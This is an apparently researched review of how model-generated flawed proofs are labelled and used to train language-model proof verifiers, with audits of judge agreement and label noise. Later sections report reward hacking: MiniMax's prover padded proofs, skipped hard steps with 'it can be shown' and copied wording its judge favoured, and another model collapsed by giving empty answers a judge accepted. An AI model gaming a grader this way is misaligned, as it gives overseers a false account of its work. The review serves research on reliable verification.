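When a = 1 and b = 2, the formula gives f = 3.5, and A and B both equal 75. The ordering of the numbers doesn't rule out such cases either, because f is larger than b whenever a is smaller than b.

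The slip changes "at least" to "greater than", which claims more than the mathematics supports. Three of the four mismatches in the sample of logic translations also made a claim too strong. It is unclear whether the model added the slip or found it in the reference proof, but a careful author would not have needed to discuss equality at this point.

### Does the error break the proof?

The last lines of the model's proof give a second argument for strictness, based on the claim that the earlier transformations strictly increased the right-hand side of the original inequality and left the left-hand side unchanged. If the claim is true, the original inequality is strict even when equality holds in the AM-GM step, because the left-hand side is at least as large as the increased right-hand side and therefore strictly larger than the original one.

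Yang and colleagues don't print the transformations, but A and B indicate what they were. Setting c, d and e equal to b in the original problem turns the right-hand side into √(AB) and the left-hand side into (A + B)/2. The model has apparently moved four of the six numbers to a common value while keeping S and T fixed.

Let m be the larger of c and (b + d)/2. Replace a, c, e with S − 2m, m, m, and replace b, d, f with m, m, T − 2m. Neither S nor T changes. The sum ac + ae + ce becomes 2Sm − 3m², which is an increase of (c − a)(e − c) if m = c, and of (e − c)²/4 if m = (c + e)/2. Because 2Sm − 3m² is concave in m, the sum also increases for every m in between. By the same argument, bd + bf + df increases for every m from (b + d)/2 to d. The chosen m lies in both ranges, so the right-hand side strictly increases.

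For the numbers 0.5, 1.7, 2, 2.2, 2.5 and 3.6, S = 5 and T = 7.5, so the left-hand side is 75, and the right-hand side is about 73.3. Here m = 2, and the replacement produces the case above, with 1, 2 and 3.5 in the roles of a, b and f. The right-hand side rises to 75. The AM-GM step is now an equality, contrary to what the model wrote, but the original inequality is still strict.

So the printed error is not fatal to this line of argument, because one can delete the discussion of equality and still have a proof if the earlier part is sound. It is unclear whether that part is sound in the model's version. If the model's transformations sometimes left the right-hand side unchanged, strictness would depend on the false claim and the proof would fail. The missing 1,500 words could also contain another mistake, and then the label would be right for a reason the example doesn't show.

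### False statements and invalid proofs

A false statement in a proof therefore doesn't always make the proof invalid. One can test this by replacing the statement with the nearest true one and checking whether the argument still reaches its conclusion. In the AM-GM example, "greater than" becomes "at least", and the closing lines still work if the transformations are correct.

The same test gives the opposite result for an olympiad solution that Barkallah and colleagues analyse. The solution first shows that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma uses this as though all nonzero elements of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second, and the lemma's proof needs the second, so replacing it with the true statement breaks the proof. The polygon proof in the previous section, by contrast, had an invalid argument but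 no false formula in the printed part.

Teams' rules for labeling proofs differ on this distinction. The table applies these rules to the AM-GM proof, assuming its unprinted part is sound.

| Rule | Likely label |
|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' instructions to the judging models: every inference must be valid, and testing special cases is not a proof | Incorrect |
| Hard2Verify, a benchmark of 200 model-written competition proofs: one wrong step makes the whole proof wrong | Incorrect |
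| Only full marks count as correct | Incorrect if the grader deducts even one point |
| Kong and colleagues: separate fatal errors from recoverable ones | Recoverable error |
| DeepSeekMath-V2: 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors | 0.5 |
| Open Proof Corpus: at least 5 of 7 points | Probably correct |

The last entry is uncertain because a judge could reasonably see the test with a = 1, b = 2 and f = 3 as generalising from a pattern, which the Open Proof Corpus doesn't allow.

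Barkallah and colleagues use one model to list the errors in each block of a proof and a second, called a calibrator, to turn the list into a verdict according to a stated level of strictness. The same list can then lead to rejection in a check before publication and acceptance elsewhere. Yang and colleagues' training data has only a true-or-false label for each proof, so a verifier trained on the AM-GM example is rewarded for answering "false" whether it objected to the harmless remark about equality, found a real gap in the transformations or guessed.

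## Who decides that a generated proof is wrong

Someone has to judge whether each refilled or rephrased proof is correct. In the learning theory paper *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) ask how many examples it takes to learn a reliable verifier. Their setting needs no judge for the incorrect examples because they derive them mechanically from the correct ones.

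### When every correct proof can be listed

Balcan and colleagues treat a proof as a sequence of steps from a finite set of possible steps. For each training problem, they assume that there are only a few correct proofs and that a source supplies all of them. These proofs form a tree with the problem at the root. Each path from the root to a leaf is a correct proof, and the tree branches where proofs diverge. At any point in the tree, adding a step that doesn't continue one of the correct proofs produces a negative example, which is automatically labelled as wrong at that step.

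Learning from such examples requires few training problems. If the right verifier is one of N candidates, then (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε training problems are enough to find, with probability 1 − δ, a verifier that makes mistakes on at most a fraction ε of new problems. With a million candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 170 problems.

The rule suits a solver that always searches in the same order, which is one of their examples. It counts every step off the tree as wrong, even a valid one, and they acknowledge that their verifier can't confirm a legitimate proof missing from the list. Nobody can list every correct natural-language proof of a competition problem, because one can reword a step, reorder the lemmas or use a different idea. Applied to mask completion, the rule would reject every refill that departs from the reference. In the human audit described below, about 123 of 216 refilled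 proofs were correct.

Balcan and colleagues also consider problems with many correct proofs, where the learner sees one random correct proof per problem and no incorrect ones. A cautious learner can keep every candidate verifier that accepts all the proofs it has seen, and accept a new proof only if all of these verifiers do. If the right verifier is among the candidates, the learner will never accept a faulty proof. But in the worst case, the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to N rather than its logarithm.

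Suppose proofs fall into a million groups, one of which is faulty, and each candidate verifier rejects exactly one group, different for each candidate. A correct proof eliminates only the candidate that rejects its group, so the learner needs examples from a large share of the groups. A single proof from the faulty group, reliably labelled as incorrect, would be enough to identify the right verifier. Some families of verifiers are easier to learn, such as those that differ only in which axioms they permit, but in general one reliable negative label can rule out as many verifiers as a great many positive ones.

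### Five judgments and a human audit

Yang and colleagues get their labels from language models. DeepSeek-R1 judges each proof three times, and GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge it once each. Under the prompt's criteria, a proof passes only if its logic is sound, its calculations are right, it covers everything the problem asks, and its notation is correct and standard. The prompt allows minor omissions but also requires a clear justification for every inference. The team keeps a proof only if all five judgments agree.

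People then check a sample from each slice. A slice is all the proofs that one generator model made from one problem source with one method, such as the proofs DeepSeek-R1 made by refilling masked Putnam solutions. The team first generates proofs for 5% of the source's problems, then compares human verdicts with the unanimous model verdicts in three rounds, which cumulatively cover about 0.5%, 1% and 2.5% of the slice. Agreement has to reach 75% in the first round, 80% in the second and 90% in the third. If a slice fails any round, the team discards all of it. Otherwise, they generate the rest and use the unanimous verdicts as labels, without anyone reading those proofs. Labels produced this way are called silver labels.

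The audit took less than 100 hours of human work, a small fraction of the time needed to label every proof by hand. Of 30 slices, 18 passed, and human agreement on those averaged 94.3%. That is higher than the 90.4% agreement between human judges in Dekoninck and colleagues' Open Proof Corpus, but they didn't first remove the proofs that were hard to judge.

### How reliable the labels are for each method

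The methods differ widely, which the average does not show. For each slice, Yang and colleagues publish the number of unanimous verdicts and a rounded rate of human agreement, so one can recover the agreement counts and total them by method.

| | Masking | Rephrasing | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slices accepted | 4 of 11 | 6 of 9 | 8 of 10 |
| Unanimous "incorrect" confirmed by people, all slices | 82 of 117 (70%) | 36 of 54 (67%) | 119 of 128 (93%) |
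| The same, accepted slices only | 39 of 41 (95%) | 22 of 27 (81%) | 109 of 115 (95%) |
| Unanimous "correct" confirmed by people, all slices | 88 of 99 (89%) | 140 of 149 (94%) | 97 of 110 (88%) |
| The same, accepted slices only | 36 of 39 (92%) | 96 of 99 (97%) | 71 of 75 (95%) |

When all five judgments were that a proof was wrong, people nearly always agreed if a model had written the proof from scratch, but disagreed almost a third of the time if it was masked or rephrased. Discarding the worst slices removed most of the disagreement for masked proofs but less of it for rephrased ones, where people still overturned 5 of 27 rejections.

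These samples are very small. The 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 38% for the 5 errors in 27, and under 1% to about 17% for the 2 errors in 41 masked proofs. Both intervals assume that the proofs are independent, but many of them are for the same problems. Only six problems make up the 5% of the 120 USAMO reference solutions.

The figures for accepted slices are probably too favourable as well, because the team used the same proofs to select slices with high agreement and to calculate these figures. If people would agree with 85% of the unanimous verdicts in a slice, a check of 20 such verdicts would still show at least 90% agreement about 40% of the time by luck. Yang and colleagues state, with 90% confidence, that true agreement in a slice that barely passes is above 79.1%. That bound is correct for 27 agreements out of 30, but the agreement rate counts only unanimous verdicts, and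 the accepted slices had between 15 and 28 of those. For 18 agreements out of 20, the bound is about 75%.

A slice can also pass when its negative labels are bad, because the threshold applies to both labels together. In the slice of OlympiadBench proofs rephrased by GPT-5-mini, people checked 21 unanimous "correct" verdicts and confirmed them all, but they overturned the only unanimous "incorrect" verdict they checked. Agreement was still 95%, so the slice passed and its 75 negative examples went into the training set, although nothing in the audit supported their labels. A separate threshold for each label would have caught the problem, but the team would have had to check more rephrased proofs to find enough rejected ones.

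### Correct proofs that the judges reject

Part of the explanation is that fewer of the rephrased proofs are really wrong, but the judges also reject correct proofs more often for some methods than for others. Among the proofs that people found correct, the judges unanimously rejected 35 of 123 masked proofs (28%), 18 of 158 rephrased proofs (11%) and 9 of 106 proofs written from scratch (8%). These rates exclude proofs on which the judges disagreed.

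Many of the mistaken rejections come from four discarded slices of USAMO proofs, which DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5-mini made by masking and rephrasing. People confirmed only 32 of the 59 rejections in these slices, compared with 48 of 51 for USAMO proofs written from scratch. The likely cause is terseness. Experts writing for other experts leave out steps their readers can supply, and a judge instructed to demand a clear justification for every inference may call each omission a gap. Barkallah and colleagues seem to have anticipated the problem, since they included an instruction not to penalise "terseness or routine gap-filling" in one of their prompts.

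Terse originals can't be the whole explanation, though, because DeepSeek-R1 also refilled and rephrased USAMO solutions, and people confirmed all 15 unanimous rejections of its versions. Yang and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1's style as more conversational, so perhaps it spells out more of the steps.

Problem difficulty probably matters too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty verifiers in reinforcement learning, including one in which a verifier without a reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Some of the disagreements between people and models may also be about how much a proof is allowed to omit, in which case neither side made a mathematical mistake.

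### Flaws that all the judges miss

The opposite error puts flawed proofs among the positive examples. People found a flaw in 11 of the 99 masked proofs that the judges had unanimously accepted, and in 3 of the 39 proofs in the accepted slices. A verifier trained on such a proof loses reward when it notices the flaw.

The judges unanimously accepted 9 of 45 flawed rephrased proofs (20%), compared with 11 of 93 flawed masked proofs (12%) and 13 of 132 flawed proofs written from scratch (10%). The higher rate for rephrased proofs fits Yang and colleagues' description of errors hidden in long stretches of correct reasoning, although nine proofs are too few to establish it.

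Ma and colleagues found that when a proof depended on a false general claim, a fatal flaw, their grader often treated the claim as true but insufficiently justified and gave partial credit. One such proof claimed that an expression is never negative, despite direct counterexamples. *QEDBENCH* (2026) likewise calls model judges of university-level proofs "overly lenient" and reluctant to give a zero to anything mathematically coherent.

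This mistake has the same cause as the rejection of terse proofs. In both cases, the judge notices that a step lacks a justification and guesses wrongly whether one exists. The only sure way to find out is to justify the step or find a counterexample, which can be as hard as the original problem.

Five judgments help less than five independent ones would, because judges tend to miss the same flaws. In the audit, across all methods, the judges unanimously accepted 33 flawed proofs and unanimously rejected 237. If the judgments were independent and each had the same chance of accepting a flawed proof, that chance would have to be about 40% to produce this ratio, and all five would agree on fewer than one flawed proof in ten. They actually agreed on more than half, even if every proof they disagreed on is counted as flawed. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result, in which nine leading models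 used as judges together gave about as much information as two independent votes.

The three judge models also wrote many of the proofs, so they may have favoured their own work. Ma and colleagues' grader, which is based on OpenAI's o3, erred most often on proofs by o3. The audit shows little sign of this bias in DeepSeek-R1, which cast three of the five votes. People confirmed 84 of the 91 accepted proofs by DeepSeek-R1 (92%) and 40 of the 43 (93%) by DeepSeek-V3.1, which wasn't a judge.

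The exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote 19 of the 33 flawed proofs that the judges unanimously accepted. Yang and colleagues discarded five of its six slices. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini also accepted those 19 proofs, so Gemini favouring its own proofs can't account for this. Its flawed proofs seem to be hard for other models to detect too, and the audit by slice is well suited to catching this kind of problem.

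### Disputed proofs

The team checked 861 proofs but reports only 657 unanimous verdicts. The judges presumably disagreed on the other 204, about a quarter of the total. These make up 27% of the masked proofs and 20% of the proofs written from scratch.

The unanimity rule removes every disputed proof from the training data. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the cases a verifier most needs to practice on. If DeepSeek-R1 detects a flaw in only one of its three readings, training on that proof could teach a verifier to detect it every time. The only flawed proofs left with correct labels are those that all five judgments rejected. Yang and colleagues keep disputed proofs in their test set, where people label every proof.

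Kong and colleagues instead have experts label the proofs on which a verifier's verdicts vary most. This produces harder examples with better labels, but only about 2,000 of them, compared with more than 15,000 model-labelled proofs in Yang and colleagues' training set.

### Checking the reported flaw

Voting also leaves the reasons for a verdict unchecked, so five judges may reject a proof for five different reasons, none of them valid. Kong and colleagues found that models' average accuracy on invalid proofs fell by 12.3 percentage points when a rejection counted as correct only if its reasons matched the experts'.

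Shao and colleagues encountered this problem while training DeepSeekMath-V2. They rewarded their verifier for predicting the expert's score, so it could report a nonexistent flaw in a bad proof and still receive full reward. To address this, they added a second check, called meta-verification. Experts rated the verifier's written analyses, and the team used these ratings to train a second model to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating, so a correct score supported by a nonexistent flaw receives little reward.

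The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The second model itself measured this quality, so part of the improvement may have come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the second model rates highly.

Shao and colleagues then used the second check to label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
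2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the system makes several assessments of whether the problem is real, and the majority decides.
3. The proof receives the lowest score that any analysis gave it, if enough of the analyses with that score pass the check.
4. If no reported problem passes, the proof receives full marks.
5. The team discards any remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

Shao and colleagues' rule differs most clearly from a unanimous vote in two cases. If only one of five readings finds the flaw in a proof, the unanimity rule discards the proof, whereas Shao and colleagues' rule can keep it as a negative example if the second check confirms the flaw and the rule requires only one such analysis. If all five readings reject a correct but terse proof, the unanimity rule labels it incorrect, but the second check can dismiss the complaints and label it correct. A terse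 proof can also receive the middle score of 0.5.

Shao and colleagues argue that it is easier to check a reported flaw than to find one. That seems right for a false formula, where the report can include a counterexample, but less so for a gap, where the checker still has to decide whether the missing step is routine. A flaw that no analysis reports is also missed under both rules, and running more analyses helps only if the verifier sometimes finds the flaw. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels "aligned well with expert judgments", which is hard to compare with the figures for each slice in Yang and colleagues' audit.

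### What wrong labels do to training

Yang and colleagues reward their verifier when its verdict matches the label, so if a label is wrong, they reward the wrong verdict.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes faulty rewards by two rates, the share of wrong responses that earn a reward and the share of right responses that don't. Gupta and Joshi explain that, if the errors are random, the learning signal keeps a fraction of its strength equal to 1 minus both rates. For a verifier with a fraction e of wrong labels, both rates equal e, so the signal keeps 1 − 2e. That is 90% with 5% wrong labels, roughly the rate for masked negatives in accepted slices, and 63% with the 19% found for rephrased negatives. If these rates hold for the whole training set, about 80 of the 1,653 masked negatives and 150 of the 825 rephrased ones are correct proofs.

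Models can learn despite much worse noise when it is random. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions while training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It still scored 72.0% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the noise. Reversing all rewards for a question resembles mislabeling a proof, because the wrong label corrupts the reward for every attempt to judge that proof. However, tolerance varies by model. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards.

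Labelling errors that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones. In a controlled arithmetic task, researchers rewarded a model for wrong answers that contained the word "python", and its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with clean rewards. Errors in labelling generated proofs also seem to follow patterns, such as rejecting terse arguments. A verifier in training can't change the proofs it receives, so it can't exploit a bad label by adding a word. Gupta and Joshi find that when errors are tied to particular inputs like this, accuracy declines gradually or the damage stays limited. But the verifier can still learn to reject terse proofs. If it is later used to reward a model that writes proofs, that model can exploit the verifier's errors because it controls how the proofs are written.

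It is less clear whether false acceptances or false rejections do more harm. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on code in which the two kinds of error weakened the signal equally. The model scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which also reports on training models on code with noisy rewards, says its results don't show that false acceptances are intrinsically more harmful.

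Human labels also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a widely used collection of human verdicts on individual steps of mathematical solutions. Measuring how much wrong labels harm a proof verifier would require training it twice on the same proofs, with labels of different quality. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, who label proof steps with Lean, acknowledge that they haven't run this comparison between Lean's labels and a model judge's.

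## What a verifier trained on these proofs learned

Yang and colleagues used 20,904 labelled proofs to train ProofRM, a verifier with versions of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Language models wrote, refilled or rephrased about 15,000 of the proofs. Most of the others are official solutions and naive negatives. The versions started from open Qwen models that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to reason step by step.

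### A reward for the verdict alone

In training, the model reads a problem and a proof, writes a check of the proof, and ends with a verdict of "true" or "false". It does this eight times per proof. Each attempt earns a reward if its verdict matches the label, regardless of the reasoning before it. Yang and colleagues first tried training the model to imitate the labelling models' written checks, but its reasoning got worse, probably because it copied those models' stylistic quirks.

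With only two possible verdicts, a verifier that guesses at random earns the reward half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of good reasoning. This caused two problems in long training runs.

The verifier's checks drifted in length during training, in a direction that depended on how the algorithm weighted tokens, the small units of text that a model writes. Some algorithms give each token in attempt i the weight 1/(N|oᵢ|), where N is the number of attempts and |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in that attempt. Every attempt then counts equally, so a token in a short attempt counts for more. Under this weighting, the checks shrank until some contained no reasoning at all, although the average reward was still rising. Other algorithms give every token the same weight, 1/Σ|oⱼ|, so long attempts count for more. The checks then grew longer and became repetitive.

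Length matters because it goes along with the verdict. There is little to write about a correct proof, but a rejection has errors to explain. Yang and colleagues therefore think that favouring short checks pushes the model towards accepting proofs, and favouring long ones pushes it towards rejecting them. Their remedy is a weighted average of the two schemes:

weight of a token in attempt i = η/(N|oᵢ|) + (1 − η)/Σ|oⱼ|, with η = 0.6.

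If one attempt has 1,000 tokens and another has 9,000, weighting attempts equally splits the influence 50–50, while weighting tokens equally splits it 10–90. A weighted average that puts 0.6 on the first split and 0.4 on the second gives 34–66. Yang and colleagues chose 0.6 by trial, and it kept the length stable for all three model sizes.

The other problem was garbled reasoning that still ended in the right verdict. In one printed example, the model goes back and forth about how to format its answer, repeats several times that it needs to find an error, names a few vague ones and correctly answers "false". The reward makes such text more likely. Within five to ten training steps after such text appeared, the reward could fall almost to zero.

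To prevent this, DeepSeek-V3.1 acts as a fluency judge, screening each check for repeated words, loops, irrelevant insertions and conclusions without reasoning. A flagged check gets no reward, even if its verdict is right. The judge is given only the check, without the problem or the proof, so that the mathematics can't distract it. In one stretch of training it flagged between 0.6% and 2% of the checks. People inspected about 50 of the flagged checks and found that more than 96% were bad. Of 50 unflagged checks, two (4%) were bad. If that is typical, the judge missed more bad checks than it caught, though it caught enough to prevent frequent collapses.

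### Accuracy on three sets of proofs

The main test set has 238 proofs of 51 problems that were not in the training data. People labelled 141 of the proofs valid and 97 flawed. The table gives percent accuracy before and after training on this set, on 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, and on ProofBench, a set of proofs that Ma and colleagues graded.

| Test proofs | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
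| Yang and colleagues' own | 71.6 → 76.8 | 71.9 → 79.0 | 72.5 → 82.4 |
| Open Proof Corpus | 70.8 → 75.7 | 69.4 → 77.4 | 70.2 → 81.3 |
| ProofBench | 59.3 → 67.5 | 59.8 → 68.5 | 56.9 → 69.4 |

A verifier that accepted every proof would score 59% on the first set. The 8B model's gain on that set is only about 12 proofs, and each accuracy figure has a margin of error of more than five points, so this result alone would be weak evidence. But all nine comparisons show a gain. Model size made almost no difference before training and a clear difference afterwards, which suggests that the larger models already had abilities they weren't using.

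The 32B version also did better on the first set than GPT-5-mini (74.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (74.5%), two of the three models that supplied its training labels. It could outperform them because each label required five matching judgments and people had removed the worst slices of the data.

ProofRM-8B was less accurate on the Open Proof Corpus than OPC-R1-8B, which Dekoninck and colleagues trained on that corpus. The two models started from about the same accuracy, but OPC-R1-8B reached 83.8% with 1,733 human-labelled proofs, while ProofRM-8B reached 75.7% with twelve times as many proofs. Even the 32B version of ProofRM stayed below OPC-R1-8B. Some of the gap arose because OPC-R1-8B had trained on proofs written by the same models as the test proofs and marked by the same judges under the same rules about omissions. Still, anyone who knows which kind of proof a verifier will check may do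 better with a modest number of human labels for that kind.

A proof's writing style also has a large effect on the verifier's score. Yang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro rewrite their test proofs in the style of a textbook, a research article and a mathematics forum, keeping the logical structure. ProofRM-8B scored 68.5% on the textbook versions, 67.5% on the article versions and 58.2% on the forum versions, between 1.5 and 3.3 points more than the untrained model. Forum posts are terse and assume a lot of the reader, and the verifier did no better on them than if it had accepted every proof. Part of the drop may come from incorrect labels, because a proof that loses a few steps in the rewriting may no longer count as complete.

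To test best-of-k selection, Yang and colleagues collected 48 proofs for each of 18 recent competition problems, leaving out problems that every model or no model could solve. A single true-or-false verdict would leave many proofs tied, so they ran the verifier eight times on each proof and averaged the verdicts. ProofRM-8B chose better proofs than its untrained version and matched or beat some of the larger commercial models. With only 18 problems, small differences between verifiers are weak evidence of which is better.

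### How many flawed proofs it catches

Overall accuracy doesn't show the balance between false acceptances and false rejections, but a breakdown by type of error can. Yang and colleagues sorted 97 flawed proofs by whether the error was in a premise, the reasoning or a conclusion.

| Type of error | Proofs | Caught before training | Caught after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified assumption | 15 | 53.3% | 61.7% |
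| Incomplete logic | 55 | 42.7% | 56.8% |
| Invented conclusion | 27 | 41.3% | 55.6% |

The test set contains exactly 97 flawed proofs, so these are presumably the same ones. For the 8B model, the share caught before training is

(15 × 53.3 + 55 × 42.7 + 27 × 41.3) / 97 ≈ 44%,

and the same sum with the last column gives 57%. In numbers of proofs, that is an increase from about 43 to about 56.

Subtracting the correct rejections from all correct verdicts gives the number of valid proofs accepted. Before training, an accuracy of 71.6% on 238 proofs means about 170 correct verdicts. Of these, 43 were rejections of flawed proofs, so about 128 were acceptances of valid ones, or 91% of the 141. After training, there were about 183 correct verdicts, of which 56 were rejections of flawed proofs and 127 were acceptances of valid ones, or 90%. Almost all the improvement therefore came from catching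 more flawed proofs, with almost no increase in rejected valid ones. The trained verifier still accepted 43% of the flawed proofs.

These flawed proofs seem harder to catch than those in the Open Proof Corpus. Of the 292 proofs that Yang and colleagues used from that corpus, 185 are flawed. The untrained model scored 70.8% on them, so it must have caught at least 54% of the flawed proofs, even if it accepted every valid one. It caught 44% of the pipeline's flawed proofs. This fits the claim that masking and rephrasing hide errors well, although the disputed proofs in the pipeline's test set also make that set harder.

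Newer general models catch more flawed proofs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, rejected 70.6% of the flawed proofs in the difficult test by Kong and colleagues, but it accepted only 78.1% of the valid ones.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Yang and colleagues print the checks their model wrote, before and after training, of a proof about the game of S's and O's. The proof is a slightly different version of the refilled proof described earlier and has the same flaw: the second player's strategy may never produce a trap. Before training, the model wrote that the strategy was "not fully detailed" but treated this as excusable and accepted the proof.

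The trained model rejected the proof for the right reason, which is that the proof assumes the second player can always build a trap. But its output also included wrong objections. One was that the proof doesn't define a trap, although the definition is in the opening lines. Another was that an odd number of empty squares has nothing to do with whether a safe move exists. That part of the proof is sound, because if every empty square had exactly one empty neighbour, the empty squares would come in pairs and their number would be even. A reader of this output would have to work out which objection mattered.

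The reward can't discourage the false objections, because the verdict is right and the text is fluent. A verifier could therefore improve partly by rejecting more proofs in general. This one still accepted 90% of the valid proofs, so it didn't reject proofs indiscriminately, but it may have learned which proofs look doubtful without always learning what is wrong with them.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) report a related finding in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. They tested verifiers on proofs and on problems with a known final answer, which reveals some wrongly accepted solutions without human graders. Reinforcement learning improved scores on proofs but not precision on final-answer problems. They conclude that models often reward style or procedure over mathematical validity.

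For this reason, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided a verdict-only reward in *MaxProof*, where they trained M3, a model from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, to write, check and repair proofs. Their verifier has to list the errors in a proof before giving one of four verdicts, from "no errors" to "fundamentally wrong". Matching a reference list of errors counts for 70% of the reward and the verdict for 30%. Under this reward, the check of the game would presumably have lost points for its false objections, or at least gained nothing from them. However, the reference lists come from other models and can also contain false objections.

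### Reading the ablation

Yang and colleagues ran ablations to measure what different parts of the training data contributed. They retrained the 8B model on three reduced versions of the data and tested it on the same 238 proofs each time.

| Training data | Share of data kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 76.8% |
| Only DeepSeek-R1 as generator | 39% | 74.1% |
| Only OlympiadBench problems | 44% | 72.9% |
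| Only rephrased proofs | 32% | 69.9% |
| No training | – | 71.6% |

They conclude from this that variety in the methods of making proofs is the key to a verifier that generalises. Training on the last reduced version gave worse results than no training at all, but that version also lost two-thirds of the data, so the missing methods may not account for the whole drop. The run with only DeepSeek-R1 is a rough control for quantity, since it kept nearly as little data and lost much less accuracy. Those two runs differ by 4.2 points, or about ten proofs.

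Label imbalance is a simpler explanation than variety. Only one in nine rephrased proofs is labeled "incorrect", so a model trained only on these proofs can earn most of the reward by accepting every proof. Unless Yang and colleagues rebalanced the labels for this run, the result may mainly show the harm of training on too few incorrect proofs. Any method that supplied more of them might have helped, including having models write proofs from scratch.

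No experiment removes only the masked proofs, so the results support the mixture as a whole but don't show what mask completion adds to it. Removing them would leave 18,594 of the 20,904 proofs, so the drop in quantity would hardly matter. For comparison, a second run could instead remove the same number of proofs written from scratch.

The test set also came from the same pipeline as the training data, with the same sources, methods and generator models. If refilled proofs contain telltale signs of error, a verifier can exploit them in the test as well as in training. The gains on the Open Proof Corpus and ProofBench are about as large, and they are better evidence in this respect because neither set contains masked proofs. So some of what the verifier learned carries over to proofs that models write in the ordinary way.

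### Rewarding a prover with this verifier

Yang and colleagues propose using such verifiers to train models that write proofs. Suppose a prover makes 1,000 attempts at hard problems and 100 are valid. ProofRM-8B would accept about 90 of the valid proofs and 385 of the 900 flawed ones, so four-fifths of the rewarded proofs would be wrong. If half the attempts were valid, about a third would be wrong.

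That doesn't necessarily make the verifier useless for training. If the errors are random, the fraction of the learning signal that remains is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. For ProofRM-8B that is 1 − 0.10 − 0.43 = 0.47, up from about 0.35 before training. *Rate or Fate?* derives that training moves towards correct answers when this number is positive, makes no progress when it is zero and collapses when it is negative. The coding experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* are also encouraging. With both error rates at 5%, the best score in training was 0.892. When the researchers rewarded 40% of wrong programs at random, it was 0.887 with 5% of right programs rejected and 0.896 with 15% rejected.

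These results are for random verifier errors, but a prover can learn to exploit errors that follow a pattern. The danger is greatest on problems the prover can't yet solve. If all eight attempts at a problem are flawed, a perfect verifier rejects them all and the prover learns nothing from them. If a verifier instead accepts each attempt with a probability of 43%, and its verdicts are independent, it will accept some and reject others 99% of the time. The prover then learns from the difference between the flawed proofs that pass and those that don't, which trains it to write flawed proofs that persuade the verifier.

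The 43% is also only a starting point, since nobody had optimised the test proofs to fool this verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without reference answers. The share of wrong solutions it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. In another experiment they review, a model trained against a true-or-false judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly by giving empty answers that the judge accepted.

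### What MiniMax's prover learned

MiniMax has seen this happen with proofs. For M2, the predecessor of M3, Chen and colleagues trained a prover against a single judge model that graded each proof with a marking scheme. The scores looked good for several hundred rounds. But MiniMax's blog post on the work, *MaxProof*, reports that the share of proofs scoring at least 0.7 out of 1 in training but at most 0.3 from an independent judge rose from 2.9% to 8.0%.

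Meanwhile, the proofs' average length grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and most now had numbered steps and a "Verification" section, even where these made no mathematical sense. The prover skipped the hardest steps with phrases such as "it can be shown", which the judge rarely flagged because the surrounding text was correct. The prover also adopted wording that this particular judge favored. Of these changes, skipping the hardest step matters most for ProofRM, because more than half of the flawed proofs in its test have incomplete logic, and it misses 43% of those.

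Chen and colleagues also had the independent judge regrade 30 proofs that had received full marks late in training. It found 17% correct, 50% partly correct and 33% incorrect.

One of the regraded proofs shows that these figures are uncertain. The problem, from the 2010 International Mathematical Olympiad, starts with one coin in each of six boxes in a row. Each move either takes a coin out of any box but the last and puts two coins into the next box, or takes a coin out of one of the first four boxes and swaps the contents of the next two boxes. The task is to determine whether some sequence of moves leaves exactly 2010^(2010^2010) coins in the last box and none elsewhere.

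The prover gave each box a weight, asserted that moves can change the total weight by any whole number, found no obstacle in a few divisibility checks and answered yes. The training judge gave it full marks. The independent judge gave it 0.05 because the central claim has no proof, which is a valid objection. But its review also gave "no" as the correct answer, and Chen and colleagues repeat this. The reason given was that with box weights of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the total always leaves the same remainder when divided by 2011. However, a single move that takes a coin from the first box and puts two in the second changes the total from 63 to 66, so the remainder changes.

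The answer is yes. One can build up more coins than necessary in the fourth box, with all the others empty, and then remove them one at a time by swapping the two empty boxes that follow, until a quarter of the target remains. Doubling that number twice then puts the target number in the last box. So the independent judge, too, reached the right verdict partly for a false reason.

For M3, Chen and colleagues put avoiding false acceptances first, even if that meant more false rejections, because a false rejection usually wastes only one attempt. Fixed rules first give a zero to empty, looping or overlong proofs. A model then strips out stock openings and headings so they can't influence the grade. Three judges score what remains, two with a marking scheme and one without, and the lowest score is the reward.

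When the lowest of three verifiers' scores decides, a proof passes only if all three accept it. If the three had ProofRM-8B's error rates and erred independently, they would all accept roughly 8% of flawed proofs and 74% of valid ones. Real verifiers tend to miss the same flaws, so taking the lowest score helps less in practice. MiniMax uses different models and instructions to try to make the errors less alike.

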